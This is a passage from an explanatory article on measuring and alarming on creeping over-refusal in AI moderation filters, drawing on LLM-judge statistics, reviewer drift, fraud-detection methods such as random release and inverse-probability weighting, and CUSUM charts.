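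Real judges tend to help less. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method on 568 conversations with AI assistants that experts had labelled as risky or safe. The experts marked 52.5% as risky, while the estimate from the judge, a Claude model, was about 65.5%. When the team combined only 100 of the expert labels with the judge's verdicts, the result was as precise as using between 143 and 157 expert labels alone. Intervals based on the judge alone were narrower but almost always missed the true figure.

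The human-labelled blocks must be a random sample of the blocks that the judge evaluates. Merad and colleagues say that practitioners violate this assumption more often than any other, typically by reusing older labels. Labels from January can't correct the judge's verdicts on blocks from June if the June requests cause the judge to make new kinds of errors.

Very small samples are risky too. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels per batch for the usual intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets an absolute minimum of 15 and cites earlier work in which the method sometimes did worse than human labels alone when there were very few labels.

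### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single look at the data. Suppose an operator audits some blocks every week and raises an alarm if the wrong-block share is significantly above a limit of 25%. If the true share is exactly 25% and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm after t weeks is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵗ

which is 46% after 12 weeks and 93% after a year. GLIDE's *Monitors*, documentation for the software library that Merad and colleagues built, calls this problem "peeking".

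The solution is an anytime-valid bound. After each check t, the monitor calculates a lower bound Lₜ on the average wrong-block share so far, in such a way that

Pr(the true average is at least Lₜ at every check) ≥ 1 − δ

The operator raises an alarm when Lₜ exceeds the limit. If δ is 5% and the true average never exceeds the limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the operator checks every day for ten years.

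A betting game shows how this is possible. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that more than 25% of blocks are wrong. Every wrong block multiplies her money by 1.75 and every correct one by 0.75. If 25% are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.75 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 1, so she can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair and unfavourable games, then implies that her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The operator can therefore treat reaching $20 as an alarm. If 55% of blocks are wrong, this will take roughly 20 blocks on average.

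The best bet size depends on the size of the drift. If 35% of blocks are wrong, the bets above are too large, and she would need more than 300 blocks. With bets about half that size, she would need about 120. Nobody knows the size of the drift in advance, so GLIDE averages over many bet sizes.

A monitor that averages over its whole history reacts slowly to a recent change. Suppose the share of blocks that are wrong is 19% for a year and then jumps to 55%. The full-history average doesn't pass 25% until the eleventh week after the jump, and the alarm comes later than that. An average over the latest eight weeks passes 25% in the second week.

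### What prediction-powered monitoring gains

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (ICML 2026) combines an anytime-valid bound with prediction-powered estimates. The monitor raises an alarm if a lower bound on the model's average error rate since launch exceeds an upper bound on its error rate before launch by more than a tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the judge is, provided some human labels keep arriving.

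In the language-model experiment, a small model answered questions, and from step 200 the team added harder ones that it couldn't answer. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 with only a judge's label. The model's true average error rate crossed the limit at step 280.

| Monitor | Average step of the alarm | Delay after the limit was crossed |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | About 530 | About 250 steps |
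| True labels and judge | About 500 | About 220 steps |

The judge's labels cut the delay by about 12%, a modest gain for 15 extra labels per step, but the quality of the judge made a clear difference. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In an image-classification test, the monitor with both kinds of label raised an alarm about 160 steps after the limit was crossed, while the monitor with only true labels took about 200. A monitor without new true labels never raised an alarm.

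The gain is small partly because the judge's average plus a correction can fall outside the range of 0 to 1, where an error rate must lie. The bound has to allow for this wider range, which offsets some of the precision that the judge adds.

The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. An operator who wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer for an alarm with either monitor. None of the tests involved a moderation filter, and errors rose far more suddenly than they would with creeping over-refusal. For a filter that blocks 10,000 requests a month, reading a few hundred more blocked requests may be simpler than building a judge to avoid some of that reading.

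### When reviewers disagree

So far, we have treated the human verdict as the truth, but people disagree about borderline requests. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), at least three people judged each short piece of AI-generated video and could mark it as arguable. Their moderation decisions agreed strongly. Of the pieces an automated judge flagged, 96.1% were correctly flagged if arguable pieces count as harmful, but 81.4% if they count as safe. The share of wrong flags was therefore about 4% or 19% for the same videos and human verdicts.

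Before the audit, an operator has to decide how to count arguable blocks, and then keep to that rule. Otherwise a change in the rule could look like a large rise in over-refusal. Publishing the over-refusal rate both with and without arguable blocks would show readers how much the rule affects the result.

Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, separate reliability, which is whether reviewers agree with one another, from correctness, which is whether they agree with a "golden set" that experts have labelled. They measure reliability with Cohen's kappa:

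κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each call 19% of blocks wrong, they will agree on 69% of blocks by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only about 0.68. Tian and colleagues take a low kappa as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the golden set, they are probably all misreading the policy in the same way, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't help.

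Having several people read each block removes some individual mistakes. In Pinterest's tests on two policies, Dobi and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three reviewers caught about 3 percentage points more violations than a single reviewer and wrongly flagged 1.3 to 1.9 points fewer harmless items. With a fixed budget, though, having more people read each block means reading fewer blocks. Reading 800 blocks once instead of 400 would reduce January's margin from 3.8 to 2.7 points, but it wouldn't reduce a bias that the reviewers bring to every block. A reasonable compromise is to have two people read a random quarter of the sample and an expert settle their disagreements.

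### When reviewers' standards drift

*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) uses the term annotation drift for label changes caused by the annotators or the procedure, for example when a team member leaves. In a block audit, this can look like creep. If June's reviewers are more lenient and call 5% of correct blocks wrong, they will report a wrong-block share of 23% for a filter whose true share is still 19%.

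A human labeller's accuracy can fall within an hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studied people who each labelled 200 images in a row and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first half and the second. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse.

Hidden repeats, which are items an annotator labels twice without being told, can reveal some inconsistency in human labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a figure of speech in research papers, including whether they found each one annoying. Of the 80 hidden repeats each annotator saw, one gave the same label both times on 61 and the other on 67. One annotator called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. But only two of that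 annotator's 80 repeats had changed to "annoying", far too few to prove a shift. Hidden repeats can therefore miss a change that nearly doubles how often an annotator uses a rare label.

Because the items came in random order, any drift affected all groups of papers about equally, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the absolute rates. An operator can do the same by mixing old and new blocks in one queue, in random order and without dates. The same reviewers then judge January's and June's blocks on the same day and by the same standard.

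Relabelling also measures how far the standard has moved. Suppose June's reviewers reread 200 of January's audited blocks and change ten labels from correct to wrong and one from wrong to correct. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the reviewers have probably become more lenient. But the net change is nine blocks in 200, or 4.5 points, which can't explain a rise from 19% to 55%.

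Gold items, the old cases with known answers, show whether reviewers are becoming less accurate and not just judging differently. Collecting enough verdicts on them is slow, because detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% requires about 140 per period. The operator also has to update the gold items when the policy changes. Pinterest ties every label to a version of the policy and sometimes relabels old items under the new one, so that figures from before and after a change are comparable.

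### Mistakes that every reviewer shares

A company's auditors usually learn the policy from the same rulebook as the people who built the filter, so they may share its mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta staff, proposes checking audits against successful appeals. Appeals are a biased sample, but each genuine reversal is a wrong block that the operator has admitted, so there were at least as many wrong blocks as genuine reversals. If a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, and it reverses 47,000 out of a million on appeal, it has broken the promise unless more than 36.2% of those reversals were not genuine corrections.

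Comparing the reversals with the audit instead can reveal errors in the audit or the appeal records, but it isn't a way to detect a worsening filter. January's audit puts the number of wrong blocks at no more than about 2,280. If users had won 2,500 appeals against January's blocks, either the audit or the appeal records would be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues show that if both are sound, this comparison raises an alarm no more often than the audit's interval misses the true number, however bad the filter is. This is because a good audit finds more wrong blocks as the filter gets worse, which raises the limit that reversals would have to exceed.

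A small number of overturned appeals doesn't show that wrong blocks are rare. June's 110 overturned appeals are consistent with 5,500 wrong blocks. If the appeal reviewers misread the policy in the same way as the auditors, both groups' counts will be too low.

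## What does fraud detection do differently, and what carries over?

Reviewers can usually tell whether a block was right by reading the request. A bank can't do the same with a payment, because the record of a €60 purchase may look the same whether the cardholder or a thief made it. But if the bank approves a thief's purchase, the cardholder will usually notice and complain. Fraud teams therefore eventually get labels for most of the payments they approve, but not for the ones they decline.

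### Where the labels come from

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on one in daily use. Simple rules first deny payments that look clearly fraudulent. A classifier then scores the rest, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. Other cardholders find frauds on their statements and dispute them. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, such as a month, the system records it as genuine.

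A dispute can end in a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant. Chargebacks are imperfect labels for fraud because they have other common causes, including processing errors and goods that never arrived, according to a paper by Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Some customers also dispute payments they did make, according to the *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of OSMP, a French payment-security observatory chaired by the central bank.

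Labels can also get lost. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) matched 111,897 of 122,913 reports of card fraud at the Spanish bank BBVA to individual payments. Any payments behind the other 9% that were in the data counted as genuine.

Denied payments never enter this process. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the database holds only payments that passed the blocking rules. If a rule wrongly denied every purchase from a new online bookshop, cardholders would have no charges from it to dispute.

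### Selective labels

Data have selective labels when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. If only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, a study of those patients can misjudge how accurate a diagnosis is for everyone else.

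A fraud team looking for over-blocking has no labels for declined payments, which include every false positive. Its labels show the frauds it missed but not the legitimate customers it turned away. Stripe, which processes online payments, warns in its documentation that a merchant who writes a rule to allow some previously blocked payments has "no way of knowing" which of them would have turned out to be fraudulent.

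*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. An algorithm then picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. This comparison is fair if the judges receive similar cases. But contraction can only evaluate policies at least as strict as the most lenient one in use, and an operator worried about over-refusal wants to know what would happen if the filter were looser.

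Selective labels can also make the next version of a filter worse. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud system, Manapat describes a team that retrains its model after a year and gets much worse results with the same method and amount of data. The old model had blocked most of the obvious fraud, so those cases had no outcomes and were missing from the new training data.

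A moderation filter could have a more direct problem if engineers build its training set from the logs and label every blocked request as a violation. Each wrong block then becomes an example of what to block. Retraining reinforces the mistake, and the false-positive rate can creep up even if nobody decided to make the filter stricter.

### Label delay

Even when a payment is approved, it takes time to learn whether it was fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this delay verification latency. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured it in a real system, where the bank blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. In Manapat's example, disputes have 60 days to come in, so a model that goes live on 31 December has been tested on payments from October.

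A fraud label can arrive at any time, but a payment nobody disputes is labeled genuine only when the waiting period ends. Anyone who counts undisputed payments as genuine before then will include frauds that haven't been reported yet.

Monitoring can be difficult even with complete labels. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies models that predict which American mortgages borrowers will repay early. Early repayment becomes more common when interest rates fall, so Xu's method takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether the model still picks out the right loans. For one regularly retrained model, a simulation in which the link between scores and outcomes never changed reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in a standard accuracy measure (uncertainty range 57% to 100%). Most of the variation in such a measure may therefore have nothing to do with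 the model getting better or worse.

### Letting some blocked payments through

The most direct way to label blocked payments is to approve a few at random and wait to see which are fraudulent. In Manapat's invented example, a system handles a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets 5% of those through, and of these 5,000 payments, 1,000 turn out to be legitimate and 4,000 fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so the system would have blocked about 20,000 legitimate payments and 80,000 fraudulent ones. Chargebacks reveal another 10,000 frauds among the payments that scored below 50.

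These figures give every unknown in the block-rate equation from the first section. Prevalence is 90,000 out of 1,000,000, or 9%. The detection rate is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%, and the false-positive rate is 20,000 out of 910,000, or 2.2%.

The same method works on a smaller scale. Suppose a bank blocks 10,000 payments in January and releases a random 1% of them. If 19 of the 100 prove legitimate, the estimate is 1,900 wrong blocks, with a 95% range of roughly 1,100 to 2,700 by the same formula as for a block audit. The other 81 payments were fraudulent. Based on OSMP's figures, the average fraudulent card payment in France in 2024 was worth about €65, so releasing those 81 would cost around €5,300 if they were of typical size.

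The bank has to wait for the result. If these frauds came to light as slowly as in the measurements above, the bank would know about only 24 of the 81 frauds after one day. The other 76 released payments would look legitimate, so the bank would estimate 7,600 wrong blocks, four times the correct number.

A sample of 100 is enough to detect a jump in the share of wrong blocks from 19% to 55%, but not slow creep. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 25%, the bank would have to release about 740 blocked payments in each period, letting through about 600 frauds worth some €39,000.

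### Inverse-probability weighting

Releasing every blocked payment with the same probability wastes money on obvious frauds. Manapat recommends releasing more of the payments that scored just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. He suggests budgeting for the fraud that the company deliberately lets through, for example $10,000 a month.

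The released payments are then no longer a fair sample of the blocked ones, so each has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of release, as in Pinterest's sampling:

estimated wrong blocks = Σ 1 / pᵢ, over the released payments that prove legitimate

where pᵢ is the chance that the system would release payment i. This is inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose the bank divides its 10,000 blocks into two groups.

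| | Just above the threshold | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked payments | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Legitimate payments among them | 1,800 (30%) | 100 (2.5%) |
| Chance of release | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| Payments released | 90 | 10 |
| Weight of each | 67 | 400 |

The bank still releases 100 payments, but it lets through about 73 frauds instead of 81. The margin of error shrinks from about 770 wrong blocks to about 690.

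But the large weights make the estimate unstable. In most months, none of the ten released payments with high scores will be legitimate. When one is, the estimate rises by 400. Stripe had this problem when it tracked its model over a rolling 90-day window. If the system released one in 10,000 of the payments with the highest score, each released payment had a weight of 10,000, and the results changed sharply when one entered the window and again when it left.

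A company can use the same released payments to test other thresholds. In one of Manapat's examples, two released payments scored above the threshold of 50. One was fraudulent and had a weight of five, and the other was legitimate and had a weight of four, so an estimated 44% of blocked payments were legitimate. Only the fraudulent one scored above 62, so by this estimate, raising the threshold to 62 would have removed all the wrong blocks without missing more fraud. Two payments are too few to support a conclusion, but with thousands, a company could compare many thresholds without running a new experiment for each.

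The calculation assumes the payments are independent, but they often aren't. A thief whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. Manapat solves this by treating each checkout session as one event and releasing either all of its payments or none.

### Asking the customer, or asking for proof

A bank can also ask customers whether they made the payments it declined. It then gets labels for those payments within minutes, without having to let any fraud through. Not everyone will answer, and the bank has to account for this because fraud victims and ordinary shoppers may respond at different rates.

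Extra authentication lets the bank avoid some declines. With 3-D Secure, a system for online card payments, the bank can ask the buyer for a password or other proof of identity before it decides. A legitimate customer who passes completes the purchase after a few seconds' delay, and the bank gains evidence that the payment was genuine. Failed and abandoned checks are harder to interpret, because honest customers also forget passwords or lose patience.

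European rules require strong authentication for many electronic payments, but a payment company can skip it for low-risk ones if its fraud rate is below a set limit. The ECB's *Rapport conjoint de l'ABE et de la BCE relatif à la fraude* (2025) found that strong authentication is still effective but that fraudsters are adapting. For instance, a caller may pose as the bank's fraud department and talk the customer through approving a payment. OSMP estimates that such manipulation accounted for €382 million of fraud in France in 2024, or 32% of the total. A customer's confirmation is therefore good evidence that they approved the payment, but it doesn't rule out fraud.

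### Reject inference

Lenders have a similar gap in their data, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. They can estimate this from the applicants they accepted, which is called reject inference.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. The lender accepts 60 of them, and six default. The simplest form of reject inference assumes that the 40 rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same 10% rate, or four more defaults.

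This estimate is right only if the lender had no unrecorded reason for choosing between people with the same score. If loan officers turned away applicants whose documents looked forged without noting it in the file, the true number might be 15. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such reasons leads to misleading evaluations, and that existing methods often assume there are none.

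The other requirement is that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely realistic, because experts always reject certain obvious cases, so those cases never get labels. Weighting can't fix this because there are no labeled examples of those cases to weight.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs both assumptions to calculate a single answer. Without them, it can give only a range, and only for some error measures. In the loan example, anywhere from zero to all 40 of the rejected applicants could have defaulted, so the default rate for all 100 is between 6% and 46%.

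An automatic filter with a fixed threshold satisfies the first assumption, because nothing hidden affects its decisions, but it fails the second. If the bank blocks every payment that scores 0.8 or more, it has no outcomes for those payments and can only extrapolate from lower scores. Suppose 40% of approved payments that score between 0.6 and 0.7 are fraudulent, and 50% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. Extending this trend in a straight line gives 60% for the next band and 70% for the highest. Those rates imply 3,600 wrong blocks across the two groups of blocked payments in the table above, nearly twice the true 1,900. The bank could not detect this error from the approved payments.

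Random release solves both problems because the bank sets each payment's chance of release and can keep it above zero. The bank still has to guess about payments it gives no chance of release.

### How often do banks decline good payments?

A false decline is a legitimate payment that a bank or payment processor rejects. Good figures on false declines are hard to find. Central banks measure fraud closely, and OSMP (2026) put French card fraud in 2025 at €47 per €100,000 of payments, down from €53 the year before. But these figures cover fraud that got through and don't show how many honest customers the banks stopped.

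Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025) reports that banks approved less than 87% of card payments in the United States, the lowest share of any region. Insufficient funds was the top reason for declines by amount, followed by suspected fraud. The false-decline rate must therefore be lower than the total decline rate of over 13%, and probably much lower. A moderation filter's block rate is likewise only a loose upper bound on the rate at which it wrongly blocks content.

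Each payment in the BBVA data is labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. Wedge and colleagues used the bank's own risk scores for 1.852 million payments and set the threshold to catch at least 89% of frauds. At that threshold, the system flagged 289,124 legitimate payments, or about 16% of the legitimate payments in the test, and only 11.7% of its flags were correct.

 

That figure can't represent ordinary customers, because the test included only cards with at least one fraud. The researchers also chose the threshold themselves, and a flag doesn't always lead to a decline.

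Ali (2020), in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, used test payments much like canary prompts. He made card payments on two websites while varying the amount, the region and the data about the buyer's computer. In the card's home region, banks declined fewer than 5% of ordinary payments, but 40% when one factor changed. In a foreign region, they declined about 60%. Every decline was false because the payments were the researcher's own. The tests deliberately imitated unusual behaviour, so they show what triggers false declines but not how often customers experience them.

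False declines also drive customers away. According to Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024), people whose card is declined more than three times are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. A bank that tracked only complaints would miss customers who switched cards without complaining.

### The two fields compared

| | Card payments | Posts and requests to AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of truth | The cardholder knows who made the payment | A reader judges the text against a written policy |
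| Delay | Days to about two months, for approved payments only | Minutes once someone reads the item, otherwise no label ever arrives |
| Cost of releasing a bad item | Usually the price of the purchase, which someone can refund | Anything from a rude post to help with a weapon |
| Who complains | Cardholders about missed fraud, customers and merchants about declines | Mostly blocked users, and people who report posts |
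| Legal duties in the EU | Refund unauthorised payments, authenticate customers | Large platforms must handle complaints and report error rates |
| Adversaries | Thieves who buy card numbers in bulk and retry them | People who reword forbidden requests until one works |

The most important difference is where the labels come from. A fraud team releases payments because it has no other way to label many of them. An AI company can usually label a blocked request by reading it, as in the block audits described earlier. Releasing the request wouldn't produce a label by itself, because there is no equivalent of a chargeback when a chatbot helps someone write malware.

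### Random release on an AI system

Manapat says his method applies to any model that changes the world it is measured on. The logic carries over to moderation filters, but the consequences of releasing blocked items are different. If an AI company released 1% of the 10,000 requests it blocked in January, it would answer about 81 that violate its policy. In the gravest categories, such as biological weapons, even one answer could do more harm than any budget could cover.

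The case for releasing some blocked requests is stronger inside a deliberate safety margin, where the company blocks requests that it believes are probably benign. Suppose 4,000 blocks fall in the margin and 95% of them are harmless. Releasing 2% would mean answering 80 requests, about four of them violations. The company could then see how the conversations continue without interruption, which a shadow filter can't show. Reviewers would still have to read the conversations, and the company would need to exclude any topic where four bad answers could do serious damage.

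Attackers could also exploit the randomness. If the filter releases 1% of blocked requests and makes a new random choice each time, someone who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The company could instead make one random choice per account and topic and keep it, much as Manapat releases whole sessions. An attacker could then improve the odds only by opening more accounts.

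A block audit can use inverse-probability weighting without this risk, because it doesn't release any blocked content. The company can also use the weights when it retrains the filter. If reviewers read a random 1% of blocks, each one they mark as harmless can count as 100 harmless examples, which counteracts the filter's tendency to reinforce its old mistakes.

### Fallbacks and verified users

Falling back to a weaker model, like requiring extra authentication, softens the effect of a mistake. But unlike authentication, it produces no evidence about whether the suspicion was justified.

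A closer equivalent would let users show that a request is legitimate and then return them to the stronger model. For example, a security firm's administrator could confirm that an employee has permission to test a client's network. The administrator might still give a false answer, but has more to lose from doing so than an anonymous user does.

Banks also use what they know about customers in advance. OSMP notes that a bank may lift some rules for a customer who says they are going abroad. An AI company could similarly verify that certain users work in a field such as vaccine research and treat blocks on their requests as probably wrong.

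Suppose verified biologists send 50,000 requests a month, and the number blocked rises from 100 one month to 400 the next. If the company is confident that no more than 0.1% of their requests violate the policy, at most 50 blocks a month can be correct. At least 50 blocks were therefore wrong in the first month and at least 350 in the second, and the company can work this out without reading any requests. As with other trusted senders, a stolen account would break the 0.1% limit.

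If the company exempts verified users from the filter, it can still run the filter on their requests in shadow mode, without blocking any. It can then see what happens after a request that the filter would have blocked goes through, as a bank does with a released payment. But the company releases these requests because it trusts the senders, so the results apply only to people like those it has verified. For example, a programme for professional biologists would reveal little about wrong blocks on school biology questions, because high-school students couldn't join it.

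## How are the signals combined into an alarm and a diagnosis?

Canaries, appeals, shadow comparisons, shift statistics and audits each give the operator a new number every week or month. The operator needs a rule for when a number has risen enough to investigate, and a way to work out why it rose. Comparing each week with the one before can reveal a sudden fault, like the bug that briefly doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025, but not a gradual creep.

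### Why comparing each week with the last one fails

Suppose a filter's false-positive rate starts at 0.19% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a week. The operator measures it exactly and raises an alarm if it rises by 0.03 points or more in a week. Each weekly rise is only 0.01 points, so the alarm never goes off. After a year the rate is 0.71%, nearly four times its starting level.

Comparing longer periods can help detect gradual drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review, notes that small windows of data are better at catching sudden drift but might miss gradual changes. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that runs two checks every four hours. One compares the current quality score with the past week and warns if it has dropped by 1.5 points. The other compares the past week with the past 30 days and warns if there is a gap of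 1 point.

But even the 30-day window moves, so if the score falls steadily by 0.08 points a day, the past week's average is only about 0.9 points below the 30-day average. The score could fall 29 points in a year without setting off either check.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, compares every week with the same frozen baseline and adds up the excess. If f₀ is the baseline rate and fₜ the rate in week t, the running total is

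Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (fₜ − f₀) − k)

The constant k is an allowance that the operator subtracts each week, so that small fluctuations don't accumulate. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit h. With a baseline of 0.19%, an allowance of 0.02 points and a limit of 0.10, the example runs like this:

| Week | False-positive rate | Points above baseline | After the allowance | Running total |
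|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.22% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.23% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The alarm goes off in week six, when the rate is 0.25%. Bourazas (2026) explains in the university course *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the size of the shift the operator wants to detect, so an allowance of 0.02 suits a lasting rise of 0.04 points.

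The operator can also roughly date the change to the week after the total was last zero. Here that is week three, two weeks after the drift began, so the operator should look for filter updates made somewhat before the estimated date.

The same sum can be applied to other signals. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study that applied it to maximum mean discrepancy, which measures change in embeddings, on recordings used to detect COVID-19.

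### What noise does, and how to set the limit

A weekly audit of 400 blocks gives the false-positive rate with a standard error of about 0.02 points. This noise makes the weekly comparison misleading, because even without drift, chance alone produces a jump of 0.03 points in about one week in seven.

The cumulative sum is less sensitive to noise because high and low errors partly cancel out. With the same noise and a limit of 0.10, it raises the alarm in week five, six or seven about nine times in ten.

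A limit of 0.10 is stricter than this audit needs. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of weeks between false alarms when nothing has changed:

(eˣ − x − 1) / (2k²), where x = 2k(h + 1.166)

Here k and h are in units of the noise, so an allowance of 0.02 gives k = 1 and a limit of 0.10 gives h = 5. With these values, the formula gives one false alarm in about 113,000 weeks. An operator who would accept one in 500 weeks can use a lower limit and get the alarm sooner.

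| Blocks audited per week | Noise | Limit for one false alarm in about 500 weeks | Typical week of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.02 points | 0.046 | Four or five |
| 100 | 0.04 points | 0.18 | Seven |

If the operator audited only 100 blocks a week but kept the limit at 0.10, it would get a false alarm about once every 69 weeks. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) offers free software for such calculations, including for an average that drifts steadily.

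The baseline needs more data than a single week provides. If it comes from one audit of 400 blocks and is 0.02 points too low, the error cancels the allowance. With the limit of 0.046, false alarms then occur about every 12 weeks instead of every 500. After ten weeks of audits, the typical error is much smaller, but a baseline that is too low by this smaller amount still causes false alarms about every 120 weeks.

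The formula also assumes that each week's error is independent of the last, which is false if one busy customer's odd requests continue from week to week. In an example by Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring measurements cuts the interval between false alarms from 200 to 38. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports an extreme case from AI agents that predict their surroundings. The noise in their prediction errors changed over time, and a cumulative sum had a false-positive rate above 95%.

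Setting the limit from the operator's own drift-free data is safer. The operator collects weeks in which audits were steady and the filter and policy didn't change. It cuts them into stretches of a month or so, shuffles the stretches into thousands of artificial years, and runs the cumulative sum on each. It then chooses the limit that produces false alarms as rarely as it wants. Shuffling whole stretches preserves most of the correlation between neighbouring weeks.

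Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, also set limits by simulation, recalculating them at every step so that they stay valid when the number of items varies. Their chart tests whether a classifier's scores still match how often the event occurs. With one labelled outcome per step, it took 234 steps on average to raise a false alarm and 37 to detect that the odds of an event were twice what the scores implied. An operator could feed its audited blocks into such a chart to learn when the scores need recalibrating.

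### When to reset the baseline

Franck and colleagues point out that drift detectors for machine learning usually compare new data with the average of everything so far, while factories set a fixed target from an initial period. In the running example, an average of all weeks rises along with the drift and delays the alarm from week six to week ten. If the baseline is the average of the previous three weeks, each new week is exactly 0.02 points above it, the allowance cancels that difference, and the alarm never goes off. A fixed reference can also need substantially less computing, according to *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tried both kinds.

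Resetting a fixed baseline on a schedule lets slow drift go undetected again. Suppose the false-positive rate rises by 0.002 percentage points a week. With the original limit of 0.10, the cumulative sum triggers an alarm in week 20, when the rate is 0.23%. If the operator resets both the baseline and the sum every quarter, the sum never exceeds 0.012. The rate then doubles in less than two years without any problem showing up in a quarterly review.

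Resetting the baseline is justified when the old one no longer measures the same thing. If the policy changes, reviewers should relabel some old blocks under the new policy and recalculate the baseline from those. If the measurement method changes, the operator should run the old and new methods side by side for a few weeks and move the baseline only by the difference between their results.

Meta's figures can rise because its measurement or review process has changed. In the second quarter of 2025, adult nudity appeared to increase on Instagram because Meta had improved its measurement, although views of it had not gone up. In the next quarter, Meta attributed rises in several categories largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and improved their work.

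An operator may also choose to accept a higher rate, as Anthropic did in June when it retrained a Fable 5 classifier to block a reported bypass. The operator can then start a new chart from that rate, but it should record who accepted the increase and why. It should also keep plotting the total increase since launch, because small accepted increases add up.

### From an alarm to a cause

*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) continuously runs a test that needs no labels and requests true labels only when that test signals a change. A second test then uses those labels to confirm or cancel the alarm. On benchmark data, this method outperformed a widely used detector that needs a label for every item, while using far fewer labels.

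The second test can only cancel alarms, so the two tests together miss at least as many real changes as the first does alone. For example, when a novel enters the public domain, no unlabelled signal changes, so nobody requests labels. An operator should keep a small audit running even when the signals are stable.

Once an alarm holds up, the pattern across signals suggests where to look.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
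|---|---|---|
| Canaries and block rate both up | The filter has become stricter | Run the frozen reference filter on the same traffic and label what is newly blocked |
| Canaries flat, block rate and scores shifted | Users are sending different requests, harmless or not | Audit a random sample of recent blocks, sorted by topic |
| Only appeals up | A new appeal button, new eligibility rules or a campaign, or wrong blocks in a group too small to move the totals | Audit blocks that nobody appealed, and split appeals by language and topic |
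| Everything flat except the audited wrong-block share | The policy, the world or the reviewers' standards have changed, or wrong blocks have replaced correct ones | Have reviewers relabel old and new blocks, mixed in one queue |

In the last row, January's audit found that 19% of blocks were wrong, and June's found 55%. If reviewers reread January's blocks in June and judge about 55% of them wrong, the standard for judging them has changed. The operator should then check whether the written policy changed too. If it did, the filter is out of date, and if it didn't, the reviewers have drifted. If the reviewers still judge 19% of January's blocks wrong, the filter is blocking more harmless requests and fewer violations than before.

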